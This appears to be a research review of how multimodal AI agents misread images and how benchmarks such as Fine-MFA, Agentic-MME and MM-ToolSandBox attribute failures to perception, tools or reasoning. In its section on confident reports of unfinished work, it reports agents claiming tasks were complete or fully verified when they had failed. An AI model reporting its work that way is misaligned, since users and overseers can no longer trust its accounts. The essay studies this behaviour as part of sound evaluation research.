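*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows one such mistake through a reimbursement claim. At step 25, the agent has a worksheet on screen that gives grade B for one segment of the claim. At step 26, it describes that segment as grade A. The error has no visible effect until step 75, when the agent applies the 100% allowance for grade A instead of the 80% allowance for grade B, making the allowance a quarter too high. At step 83, the agent enters the inflated amount.

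The later steps make sense if the grade is A. Repeating the calculation would confirm the amount, and looking up the rate for grade A would confirm the rate. To find the mistake, the agent would have to reread the worksheet, but it had no obvious reason to because its own text already contained a grade.

The letter A doesn't look wrong, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected faults into agents' tools. The agents pointed out the fault 91% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a wrong but believable value.

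### Why models trust their notes over the picture

A model can often still see the image while it reasons, so it could correct a false note about it at any time. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested whether models do this. They used ten open models that reason in writing before they answer, and began the reasoning with one false sentence about the image, such as the wrong colour for a wall. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without the sentence and with a true sentence in its place.

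On photographs, the models recovered from the false sentence and gave the right answer in 49.8% of cases, and they gave the answer it implied in 46.0%. A neutral sentence in the same position left accuracy at 94.3%, so adding a sentence did little harm by itself. When a written description replaced the photograph, the models recovered in 86% of cases. They can evidently correct a false statement, but they do so far less often when the evidence is an image.

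Recovery was better on charts (69.1%) and on maths problems shown as pictures (77.6%). Lyu and colleagues point out that a false number often clashes with the other printed evidence, whereas a wrong colour is as plausible as the right one. The grade on the worksheet is more like the colour, since a wrong grade can look as plausible as the right one.

The models that accepted the false sentence were still attending to the right object, but they almost never questioned the sentence. Starting the sentence with "Looking at the image" made recovery even rarer. The researchers wrote the sentence themselves, so the test differs somewhat from a natural misreading, which is probably harder to correct because the model has already failed to read the detail once.

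Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, tested which parts of a model's old reasoning lead it to a wrong answer when the image changes. They had 16 models reason about an image, replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer, and asked the models to reconsider with the old reasoning still in context. Deleting the old observations and deductions raised the share of correct answers by 44 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the old final answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred. A harness that removes a wrong conclusion but keeps the observations behind it may therefore get the same conclusion again.

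Even a corrected reading can revert. After models had switched to the right answer, Fan and colleagues deleted the new observations from the models' text but left the new image in place. The models went back to the old answer in 69% of cases, compared with 7% for models that had never had the old reasoning. Something similar could happen in a long agent run if the harness shortens the conversation and drops the correction but keeps the original note.

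### What 270 failed runs show

*Fine-MFA*, from November 2026, tests how well agents can trace a failure to its source. Zhao and colleagues collected 270 failed runs, 163 from simulated household tasks and 107 from desktop computer tasks. Two annotators independently looked for the earliest error that contributed to each failure, then agreed on a final account. The diagnosis depended on visual evidence in 145 runs, which the paper calls cross-modal. The text, actions and feedback were enough to diagnose the other 125.

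Not all of the 145 cross-modal runs are perception failures, because an annotator may need a screenshot to prove that an agent clicked the wrong button even if the agent read the screen correctly. Most source errors arose in reasoning and action rather than in observing or describing the material, which is evidence against any general claim that perception causes most agent failures.

This evidence is not conclusive, because simulated household tasks make up 60% of the sample and are very different from office work. The household tasks have a median length of 11 steps, compared with 167 for the desktop tasks. Some errors that look like bad reasoning may also have begun with a misperception that the agent never wrote down.

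Zhao and colleagues then had five models diagnose the same runs, alone and in two harnesses. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, scored 45.5 out of 100 overall and 39.3 on locating the source error. The location score gives partial credit (25 points for being one step off a single-step error), so 39.3 is not the percentage of errors the model located exactly.

It did much better at citing evidence, scoring 75.7, so a model's explanation of a failed run can evidently be well sourced and still blame the wrong step. Its accounts of how errors spread scored 84.9 for whether the record supported the claimed links, but only 15.0 for identifying the right events and 2.9 for connecting them correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped to judge that support, which may have raised the 84.9.

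Without images, the same agent's score for classifying errors fell by 6.7 points on cross-modal failures and hardly changed on other failures.

### Whether a diagnosis helps the agent recover

To test whether a good diagnosis helps, Zhao and colleagues restarted each failed task just before the source error and gave a new agent the annotators' diagnosis. The brief version described the error and its type. The detailed version added the evidence, including images, and an account of how the error spread. Five models attempted every task with each version. For the cross-modal failures, the researchers also tested each addition separately. The table shows the percentage of these runs that succeeded.

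| Diagnosis given to the agent | Cross-modal failures (725 runs) | Other failures (625 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 32.83 | 28.64 |
| Brief, plus how the error spread | 34.07 | – |
| Brief, plus evidence | 35.45 | – |
| Detailed (both additions) | 35.31 | 28.00 |

The detailed diagnosis raised recovery by 2.48 percentage points on cross-modal failures (18 more successes in 725 runs) and lowered it by 0.64 points on the others (four fewer in 625). Both effects are very small and compatible with no effect, since their 95% intervals run from −0.55 to 5.66 points and from −4.32 to 3.04. It is plausible that visual evidence helps most with visual failures, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

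About two-thirds of the runs failed even though the agent had a diagnosis of the earlier mistake and could restart from a point before it. In one task, the agent had to move a plum. According to the diagnosis, the earlier agent had wrongly chosen a plate, but GPT-5.6 Luna moved the plate again. In another task, Qwen3.5-27B used the diagnosis to find and pick up a can, but then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter.

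### The hotel slide

An agent that checks its work before finishing doesn't need an outside diagnosis, but many agents check badly. Pi3AI sorts TOBench's checking failures into three kinds: no visual check, only non-visual checks, and incomplete checks.

The run that produced the birthday slide for the hotel shows how these overlap. The agent generated a picture of the boy in a spacesuit, opened it and approved it. It then opened the slide template, which had a text field with the placeholder "Welcome Title". It left that field unchanged and added new text boxes for the title and greeting, then added the picture and the hotel's logo.

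After saving the slide, the agent extracted its text, requested data about its shapes and listed the files in the folder. It concluded that the presentation looked good and declared the task done. It never viewed the rendered slide, although its rules required it to check the layout. Pi3AI reports overlapping elements and formatting errors in the result.

The agent looked at the picture but not at the slide. Its non-visual checks of the slide still returned enough information to reveal the problem. The extracted text contained only "Welcome Title", which should have been gone, and the new title and the greeting were missing.

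Another warning was in the slide data, which listed the placeholder's top edge at 664,105 units and its height as 563,562. PowerPoint files measure positions in units of 1/914,400 of an inch, so the placeholder ran from about 0.73 to 1.34 inches below the top of the slide. The agent had placed the new title at 0.5 inches, so the two almost certainly overlapped. It had also placed the logo 7.5 inches down, the full height of a standard widescreen slide. If the template has that height, the logo is off the slide.

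Viewing the slide would probably have exposed all this at once. But the agent also overlooked a plain-text result it had requested, so better vision alone might not have prevented the failure.

### Confident reports of unfinished work

Agents often report success after a failure. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed the task was complete in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these claims without looking again, even though the failure was often visible. Reporting failed actions to the agent and retrying them automatically reduced false claims somewhat but did not raise the success rate. Such reports don't catch every error, since a robot can successfully grip the wrong object.

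*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failures by agents working in a terminal. In 35 of them, the agent wrote a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. The agents couldn't see the grading criteria, so they had to invent their own tests. One agent reused its own criterion for the final check, found no new problems and reported pixel-perfect output.

Agents also check their work poorly on tasks that don't involve images. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on terminal tasks and found that they checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check indicated an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of those they correctly detected.

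### When a second look helps

A misreading survives if the agent makes it and the check then misses it:

share of readings left wrong = share misread × share of misreadings the check misses

Suppose an agent misreads 5% of values and then checks its readings. If the check misses 5% of the mistakes, only 0.25% of the values stay wrong. If the check repeats 80% of them, 4% stay wrong. A second look by the same model at the same resolution is likely to be closer to the second case, because a digit blurred by resizing is still blurred, the model is still biased toward the same readings, and its earlier note is still in its context.

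*Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models that look at an image repeatedly while reasoning. Later looks were no more accurate than earlier ones. Between one look and the next, the model's reading changed from right to wrong in 4.2% of cases and from wrong to right in 4.0%.

In 42% of the samples, the model's reasoning contained two readings that contradicted each other. To see which one the model would follow, Ma and colleagues added a correct and a wrong reading to the end of its reasoning, in both orders. Accuracy was 82.8% when the correct reading came last and 20.9% when the wrong one did. When they also added a sentence that pointed out the contradiction, without indicating which reading was right, accuracy rose to 66.6% with the wrong reading last and was almost unchanged, at 81.8%, with the correct reading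 last.

This suggests a simple fix, because a program can find contradictions in the text without seeing the image. The researchers built a detector that does this, and it raised accuracy by 8.4 points on samples with conflicting readings. It might have caught the error in the notebook tutorial, where the agent read the same file name first as "data.csv" and then as "animals.csv". It can't help with the reimbursement claim if the agent wrote "A" every time, because the text would contain no contradiction.

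#### Asking the model to check again

The way a harness requests a check can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, also swapped images during a model's reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking normally answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. When the researchers swapped the image and added a sentence about checking again to the model's reasoning, it scored 34.1%. When the request came as a new user message instead, it scored 85.4%.

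An agent's own work changes in this way, though its input files rarely do. When an agent edits a slide and renders it again, the new picture appears alongside the agent's description of the old one.

Asking the model to look again may not be enough, though. Fan and colleagues found no reliable gain from a prompt alone, but they did find one when they also blocked the model's access to its earlier reasoning during the new look. Averaged over five models, answers that matched the new image rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, and answers that matched the old one fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. About 43% then matched neither, so hiding the earlier reasoning was more reliable at preventing repeated answers than at producing correct ones.

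Checks can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Lyu and colleagues added the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" after the statement they had planted. On photographs, this helped InternVL3.5-8B most, raising its recovery from false statements by 15.1 points, but it also made the model get 1.2% of the questions wrong when the statement was true. At those rates, the check fixes more answers than it spoils only if more than about 7% of the statements are false. Some of those errors may be due to chance, since the researchers had selected questions that the model got right. On charts, the same sentence made Qwen3.6-35B lose about 20% of its correct answers when the statement was true.

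Training worked better than the added sentence. After Lyu and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on examples of checking a false statement against the image, its recovery across all three kinds of picture rose from 61.1% to 88.4%. Training on the same questions with true statements raised it only to 69.6%.

#### Voting and separate judges

An agent can also answer several times and compare the results. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, tested this on 754 geometry questions with five small models trained by reinforcement learning. For four of the five models, taking the most common answer scored higher than having the model pick the best one. VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 44.2% with a single answer, 46.4% by majority vote and 27.5% when it judged its own answers.

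Wu and colleagues conclude that the models judge better without the image, but only two of the five did so on these questions. Voting can't correct an error that the model makes most of the time.

A different model is less likely to share the first one's mistakes. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a separate judge improved the answers of two small models, and that larger judges generally helped more. When a model checked itself, the result depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. Changing only the instruction raised one model's accuracy on general picture questions from 47.2% to 52.4%. When the model wrote and answered its own check questions, results got worse as the number of questions grew, possibly because the questions carried over the model's original uncertainty.

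#### Measurements and fresh evidence

A program can often check layout more reliably than a model can. *ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a slide-making agent that makes one small edit at a time. After each edit, software renders the slide and returns the positions of the main elements, along with any overlaps, cut-off text or objects outside the slide. The agent can't submit a version with more such faults than it started with. These checks would probably have caught the overlapping title on the hotel slide.

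Tian and colleagues leave screenshots out of this step because they found that screenshots often made the agent hallucinate. A separate critic looks at the rendered slides between rounds of editing. *SeaSlides* (2026) also puts visual review last, after error messages from the software and scripted checks for faults such as blank pages. Visual review is still necessary because a slide can pass every measurement but be hard to read.

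The gain from adding screenshots can be modest. *Coding with Eyes* (2026) tested them in a system that writes and repairs programs with graphical interfaces. Visual feedback during debugging raised the share of tasks solved from 24.8% to 27.6%, and a screenshot of the fault at the repair stage raised it to 28.3%. Seeing the screen helped the system more with finding faults than with fixing them.

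Catching a misread value takes new evidence, because measuring the layout can't show whether a grade is right. For the reimbursement claim, the agent could crop the cell from the original worksheet at full resolution and have a model read it without the earlier notes. If the crop is still unclear, a staff record that also lists the grade would be a better check than reading the image a third time. The best time to check is just before step 75, when the grade first affects an amount of money.

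## How benchmarks separate perception errors from tool errors

Tracing the reimbursement mistake to one misread letter required two people to study the log of a long run and agree on a diagnosis. Benchmark developers have to make that judgement for hundreds of runs. They can change what the agent receives and compare the scores, check parts of each run automatically, or label the failures afterwards. The table lists seven designs.

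| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the correct evidence, such as the right crop | How many failures come from not finding the evidence | The crop also tells the agent where to look and what matters |
| Supply the correct tools or steps | How many failures come from poor planning | The agent still has to run the tools and read the results |
| Remove a medium, such as images | Whether the task depends on it | How accurately the agent perceives it |
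| Remove the tools | Whether the tools raise the score | Why they do, and whether repairs and harms cancel out |
| Score the cited evidence | Whether the agent can point to the right moment or place | An agent may read a detail it can't point to precisely |
| Check intermediate steps | Where a run left the expected path | Other valid paths, and whether the agent read what it found |
| Label failed runs | Which causes the labeller sees most often | Misreadings that a tool error prevented or hid |

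When VideoZeroBench requires a model to cite the time and place that support its answer, it scores that evidence. MMTB tests how a model performs when it can't open sound or video.

### Supplying evidence and checking steps

*Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies all of these designs except scored citations to one set of 418 image tasks. In one task, the agent has to find a French brand in a street photo, identify the brand to its right from a partly hidden sign, and look up facts about that second brand on the web. The agent has 13 image operations and four search tools.

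Annotators recorded how a person would solve each task and marked more than 2,000 checkpoints along the way. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 56.3% of the tasks with ready-made tools and 49.5% when it had to write its own image code. People solved 93.8%. On the hardest of three levels, Gemini solved 33.3% with ready-made tools, while people solved 82.3%.

Each visual checkpoint has two scores. The first records whether the agent used the required kind of image tool at the right step. For the second, GPT-4o mini looks at every image the agent produced and answers a question about it, such as which road name it shows. The agent passes if GPT-4o mini answers correctly for any of the images.

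On the hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.5% on using the right tool but 28.8% on producing an image that contained the evidence. Most of its image calls evidently ran without error but returned the wrong part of the picture or a version that was still unreadable. GPT-4o mini could have misread some good crops when scoring them, but human experts who rescored Gemini's runs gave almost the same average for the visual checkpoints.

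Step checks are less reliable when agents don't follow the expected steps. When GPT-5.2 wrote its own code, it used the required image tool at only 7.6% of the checkpoints on the easiest tasks, but it answered 45.3% of those tasks correctly, presumably because it read many of the details straight from the original picture. A passed checkpoint also shows only that GPT-4o mini could read the crop, and the agent may not have.

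Wei and colleagues also gave two models the correct crops, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 52.2% to 58.4% and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 42.9% to 49.4%. Adding a description of each step raised the scores to 76.2% and 72.8%, respectively. On these tasks, the descriptions helped far more than the crops.

Misreading a correct crop accounts for only 0.4% to 2.5% of each model's failures, but the way the researchers selected tasks makes such a low share likely. Annotators looked for details that a leading model missed at first glance, then processed the image until the same model could read them. The researchers kept a task only if a model such as Gemini 3 Pro reached the right answer when they walked it through the solution with the correct evidence. This removed most tasks in which the evidence itself is hard to read.

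In another 22% to 30% of failures, a crop or other operation missed the evidence. Wei and colleagues class these as unfaithful tool use, but an agent that crops the wrong region has often failed to locate the evidence, which is a perception failure. Counting these cases as perception failures raises perception's share of Gemini 3 Pro's failures from 1.4% to about 28%.

### Removing images and tools

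Some benchmark questions can be answered without looking at the images, because the wording or general knowledge is enough. The standard test for such shortcuts is to remove the images. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash solved 2.6% of the Agentic-MME tasks and GPT-5 mini solved 1.4%, so very few of the tasks can be solved through shortcuts.

Developers can also filter questions in advance. MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects, leaves out those that a model can answer from the text alone, according to *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026). A newer model may know or guess more than the models that did the filtering, so it makes sense to repeat the test without images for each new model. If a model scores 60% with images and 20% without, it has solved at most half of the questions that it couldn't already answer: (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 50%. (This assumes that adding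 the image never spoils a right answer.)

The results of removing tools are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues tested two models with image tools, search tools, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tools | Gemini 3 Flash, all tasks | Gemini 3 Flash, hardest | Qwen3-VL-235B, all tasks | Qwen3-VL-235B, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 7.4 |
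| Image tools | 47.6 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 6.3 |
| Search tools | 46.7 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 11.1 |
| Both | 52.2 | 27.2 | 42.9 | 19.2 |

The researchers conclude that the two kinds of tool reinforce each other on the hardest tasks. Qwen's results fit this: it gained 11.8 points with both, but lost 1.2 with image tools alone and gained 3.7 with search alone. Gemini gained 12.0 points with both, barely more than the 10.5 points its separate gains add up to. I would put little weight on either pattern, because the hardest level has only about 80 tasks.

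The effect of removing tools also depends heavily on the model. On VisualToolBench, GPT-5's performance dropped by 11% to 14% without tools, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7%, according to Scale Labs. Neither result is enough to identify a perception error. GPT-5 may need crops because it can't see small details in the full image, or it may benefit from doing calculations in code. DeepEyesV2's total barely changed, even though outcomes changed on almost a fifth of the problems.

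### When a misreading becomes a wrong argument

When an agent takes a tool argument from an image, a misreading can count as either a perception error or a tool error. Under TOBench's categories, for example, wrong crop coordinates can be either. Similarly, if an agent misidentifies the city in a photograph, a weather tool will work correctly but return the forecast for the wrong city.

In *M³-Bench*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) regard this dependence on the image as the core difficulty of multimodal tool use. Their benchmark has 232 tools on 27 MCP servers and compares each agent's tool calls with a reference solution. A program writes each call as a line of text, embeds the text, and pairs the call with a similar reference call to the same tool. The argument score measures how similar the paired calls are.

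This method needs no AI judge for the individual calls, and anyone can check which calls it paired. But it can't show why an argument is wrong. It may also barely register a misread digit, because a call with a width of 880 is almost the same text as one with 830.

The published argument scores seem to penalize missing calls as well as wrong values. Every model's score is slightly below the share of reference calls it made (0.433 versus 0.501 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), so most of the shortfall probably comes from calls the agent never made rather than from wrong values.

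*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating perception errors from tool errors. The Apple benchmark has 258 conversations in which a simulated user sends three to six images and the agent has to act on them in simulated apps. For example, the agent might have to read numbers off product photos, calculate a quantity and fill a shopping cart. It can search a library of 511 tools.

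Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges each run on five criteria: whether the agent completed the main action, followed the detailed instructions, used the tools validly, avoided side effects and got the information right. Ma and colleagues call it a factual error when the agent completes the main action with wrong information. The best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, succeeded in 48.8% of the conversations, and 70 of its 132 failures (53%) were factual errors. It misidentified an object in 29 of those 70 and misread fine text in 16.

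A labeller could count many of these runs as parameter errors under TOBench's categories, but Ma and colleagues have good reason not to blame the tools. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus called nearly the same share of the expected tools (80.6% and 81.0%), but their success rates differed by 15 percentage points. Merging the 511 tools into 30 larger ones with the same functions made no consistent difference.

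The "factual error" category may include more than perception errors. The judge checks information against the apps' database as well as the images, so a mistake about a database record could count. An agent may also read an image correctly and forget it later. Success was about 20 points lower when all the images arrived at the start than when they arrived gradually. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of referring back to images from dozens of tool calls earlier.

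The category can also miss perception errors. If an agent misreads a name, can't find it in the contacts and gives up, the run counts as a task failure. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion is based on a breakdown of the judge's verdicts rather than a controlled experiment.

### Why perception's share rises as agents improve

Ma and colleagues found that task failures, mostly problems of planning and execution, made up 51% of failures for the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, which has four billion parameters. For the 27-billion-parameter version, task failures made up 30%, and factual errors were the largest group, at 51%. Perception's share of failures can rise simply because other failures become rarer, so these figures don't establish that stronger models have a growing problem with perception.

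Consider two imaginary models that each attempt 100 tasks and fail only through tool errors or misperception:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | 40 | 5 |
| Tasks that get past the tools | 60 | 95 |
| Misperceptions | 20 | 32 |
| All failures | 60 | 37 |
| Perception's share of failures | 33% | 86% |
| Misperception rate among tasks reached | 33% | 34% |

Model B's perception is about as accurate as Model A's. Perception errors make up a large share of Model B's errors because it makes few of other kinds. It also makes more of them than Model A because it more often reaches the step where it has to interpret the input.

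Similarly, in MM-ToolSandBox, Claude 4.5 Opus made factual errors less often than Qwen 3.5-397B, even though they formed a slightly larger share of its failures. Factual errors made up 53% of failures for Opus and 51% for Qwen. But among the conversations in which the agent completed the main action, Opus made factual errors in 70 of 227 (31%) and Qwen in 85 of 205 (41%).

The misperception rate among tasks reached is a better measure, but it can also mislead because the two models reach different tasks. Suppose Model B reached all 60 of Model A's tasks and misperceived in 12 of them, then misperceived in 20 of the other 35 tasks it reached. On the shared tasks, its misperception rate would be 20%, compared with 33% for Model A. Its overall rate would hide this advantage because the extra tasks were harder to perceive. A fair comparison uses only tasks that both models reached.

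Perception errors can also make up a large share of a model's mistakes when the model makes few mistakes overall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. If the 73% applies to them as well, they misperceived something in only about 2% of prompts.

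### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

An agent's score can depend as much on how the benchmark combines its criteria as on how well the agent sees. An agent that makes 20 independent readings at 98% accuracy gets all of them right about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). An all-or-nothing benchmark would fail about a third of its runs, while one that weighted each reading equally would give it an average score of 98 out of 100.

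| Accuracy per reading (%) | All 20 readings right (%) | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 36 | 95 |
| 98 | 67 | 98 |
| 99 | 82 | 99 |
| 99.5 | 90 | 99.5 |

When accuracy per reading improves from 98% to 99%, the all-or-nothing score rises by 15 points and the weighted score by one. A customer who needs a correct invoice should care about the all-or-nothing score, but that score is of little use for comparing perception across benchmarks unless the developers also publish how many readings each task requires.

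Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into families of four related variants and also measured how often a model got all four right. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. If errors were independent, models with 96% to 98% accuracy on single prompts would score 85% to 92%, so the simple formula is a decent guide here.

Partial credit can hide serious mistakes. MM-ToolSandBox has a second score that compares the final data in the apps with the expected data, and a misread name lowers it only slightly, even if the message goes to the wrong person. Of the runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's and 52% of GPT-5.4's failed the stricter test. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored lower than the small Qwen 3.5-4B (0.619 versus 0.641), although it succeeded in three times as many conversations (36.4% versus 11.6%). One possible reason is that the score drops to zero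 if the agent changes data unrelated to the task.

### How far to trust the labels

To check the judge in MM-ToolSandBox, three experts each labelled the same 100 runs as passed or failed. The judge agreed with the majority on 86 runs. It passed 2 of the 56 runs that the majority labelled as failed, and failed 12 of the 44 that the majority labelled as passed.

Ma and colleagues reasonably call this judge conservative, but its strictness can distort counts of what causes failures. People considered 12 of the 66 runs it marked as failures (18%) successful, so an analysis of all 66 would assign causes to errors that people don't think occurred. The experts checked only the verdicts, so no one knows how often they would have agreed with the judge on the cause.

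Mistakes in labelling the causes of failures can push the reported share of perception errors towards one half. Suppose there are two possible causes and the labeller gets each one right 84% of the time, which is how often GPT-5.5 agreed with people about the main cause of failures on OmniGAIA. If perception really causes 80% of failures, the labeller will report 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16, or about 70%. If it causes 20%, the reported share will be about 30%. Causes are even harder to label in long runs, as the low scores for locating source errors in Fine-MFA show.

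Scores also depend on which model acts as the judge. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. The Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and other agents 1.3 points higher. Zhou and colleagues warn that judges may favour related models, reward long explanations or fill in missing evidence from their own knowledge.

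A judge model from another company may still make the same mistakes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents six questions about pictures, such as which way the wind is blowing a flag and whether two more books would fit on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong answer to each question on all three attempts. Elorian, the AI company that built the test with Scale AI, chose these six from 522, so they don't show how common such agreement is. If one of these models judged another's answer to such a question by looking at the picture, it would probably mark the wrong answer as correct, and the benchmark wouldn't count the misreading as a failure.

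The best protection against a judge misreading the image is a reference answer that people have written and checked, because the judge can then compare two pieces of text without interpreting the image. Agentic-MME instead uses a program to match final answers against the reference answers, which works because the answers are short.

Small samples add uncertainty even when every label is right. With 70 factual errors among 132 failures, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, so a difference between 51% and 53% is well within it. In Artificial Analysis' November results for VIALS-AA, the top two models were only two tasks apart out of 161. Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, M³-Bench's 211 reference solutions come from 28 kinds of task.

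### What a human baseline measures

Humanity's Sixth Sense has one of the widest recent gaps between human and model scores. It pairs 288 images and 234 video clips with open-ended questions about what a scene implies, and an answer must meet every point of a human-written rubric. People scored 93.1%, while the best model in the October 2026 paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the two models are statistically tied.

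Tool errors probably explain little of this gap, since the questions ask for short conclusions about a scene, not finished files. The gap isn't purely perceptual either. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) places the skill between raw perception and deliberate, step-by-step logic. In one example, the models mistook an aircraft's crew for visitors, although open access panels showed that people were preparing the plane. The models could have missed the panels, or seen them without drawing that conclusion.

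Human scores also depend on the test conditions. In Agentic-MME, people could use search engines and vision models, and the developers discarded tasks on which the checkers couldn't agree. Both probably raised the human score of 93.8%. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, people scored 97.0% on questions about time and 89.1% on social questions, some of which may have more than one defensible answer. A high human score is good evidence that a task is solvable and its answer key is fair. Comparing it with a model's score measures a gap in perception only if people and models receive the same image, at the same size, with the same help.

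### A minimal test of perception

Ma and colleagues suggest that future studies compare scenarios with and without visual inputs. The smallest useful version would keep the task, the tools and the prompt the same and change only the form of the evidence. Each task would need one reading, such as a serial number in a table, which the agent then passes to a tool. The agent would attempt every task under four conditions:

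1. The harness supplies the contents of the relevant crop as text that people have checked.
2. It supplies the crop as a picture, small enough to reach the model at full size.
3. It supplies the whole image, with no tools for cropping or zooming.
4. It supplies no evidence.

The difference between the first two scores measures what the agent loses by having to read a picture. Failures in the first condition can't come from vision, so they show how often the agent plans badly or misuses the tool. The drop from the second score to the third measures what the agent loses by having to locate the detail, plus any loss from resizing. The fourth score shows how often the agent can guess the right answer.

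The text must contain everything in the crop, including the other rows of the table, because with only the right serial number the agent would not have to choose the row. To make guessing harder, the developers could make two copies of each image with different random values and count a reading as correct only if the agent reads both correctly. A program can check the tool argument exactly, so the test needs no AI judge. For the human baseline, people would read the same crops without aids.

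A moderate number of tasks would be enough, because each task serves as its own control. Suppose that out of 200 tasks, the agent solves 24 only when given the text and four only when given the picture. The loss from reading the picture is (24 − 4) / 200, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15 points. Repeating every condition a few times would show whether the agent consistently misreads the same pictures or makes errors that vary between runs.

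This works for digits, names and table cells, but nobody can write down a tone of voice without interpreting it. To test tone, the developers could record the same sentence sincerely and sarcastically, and require a different tool call for each. An agent that relies on the words alone would make the same call both times.
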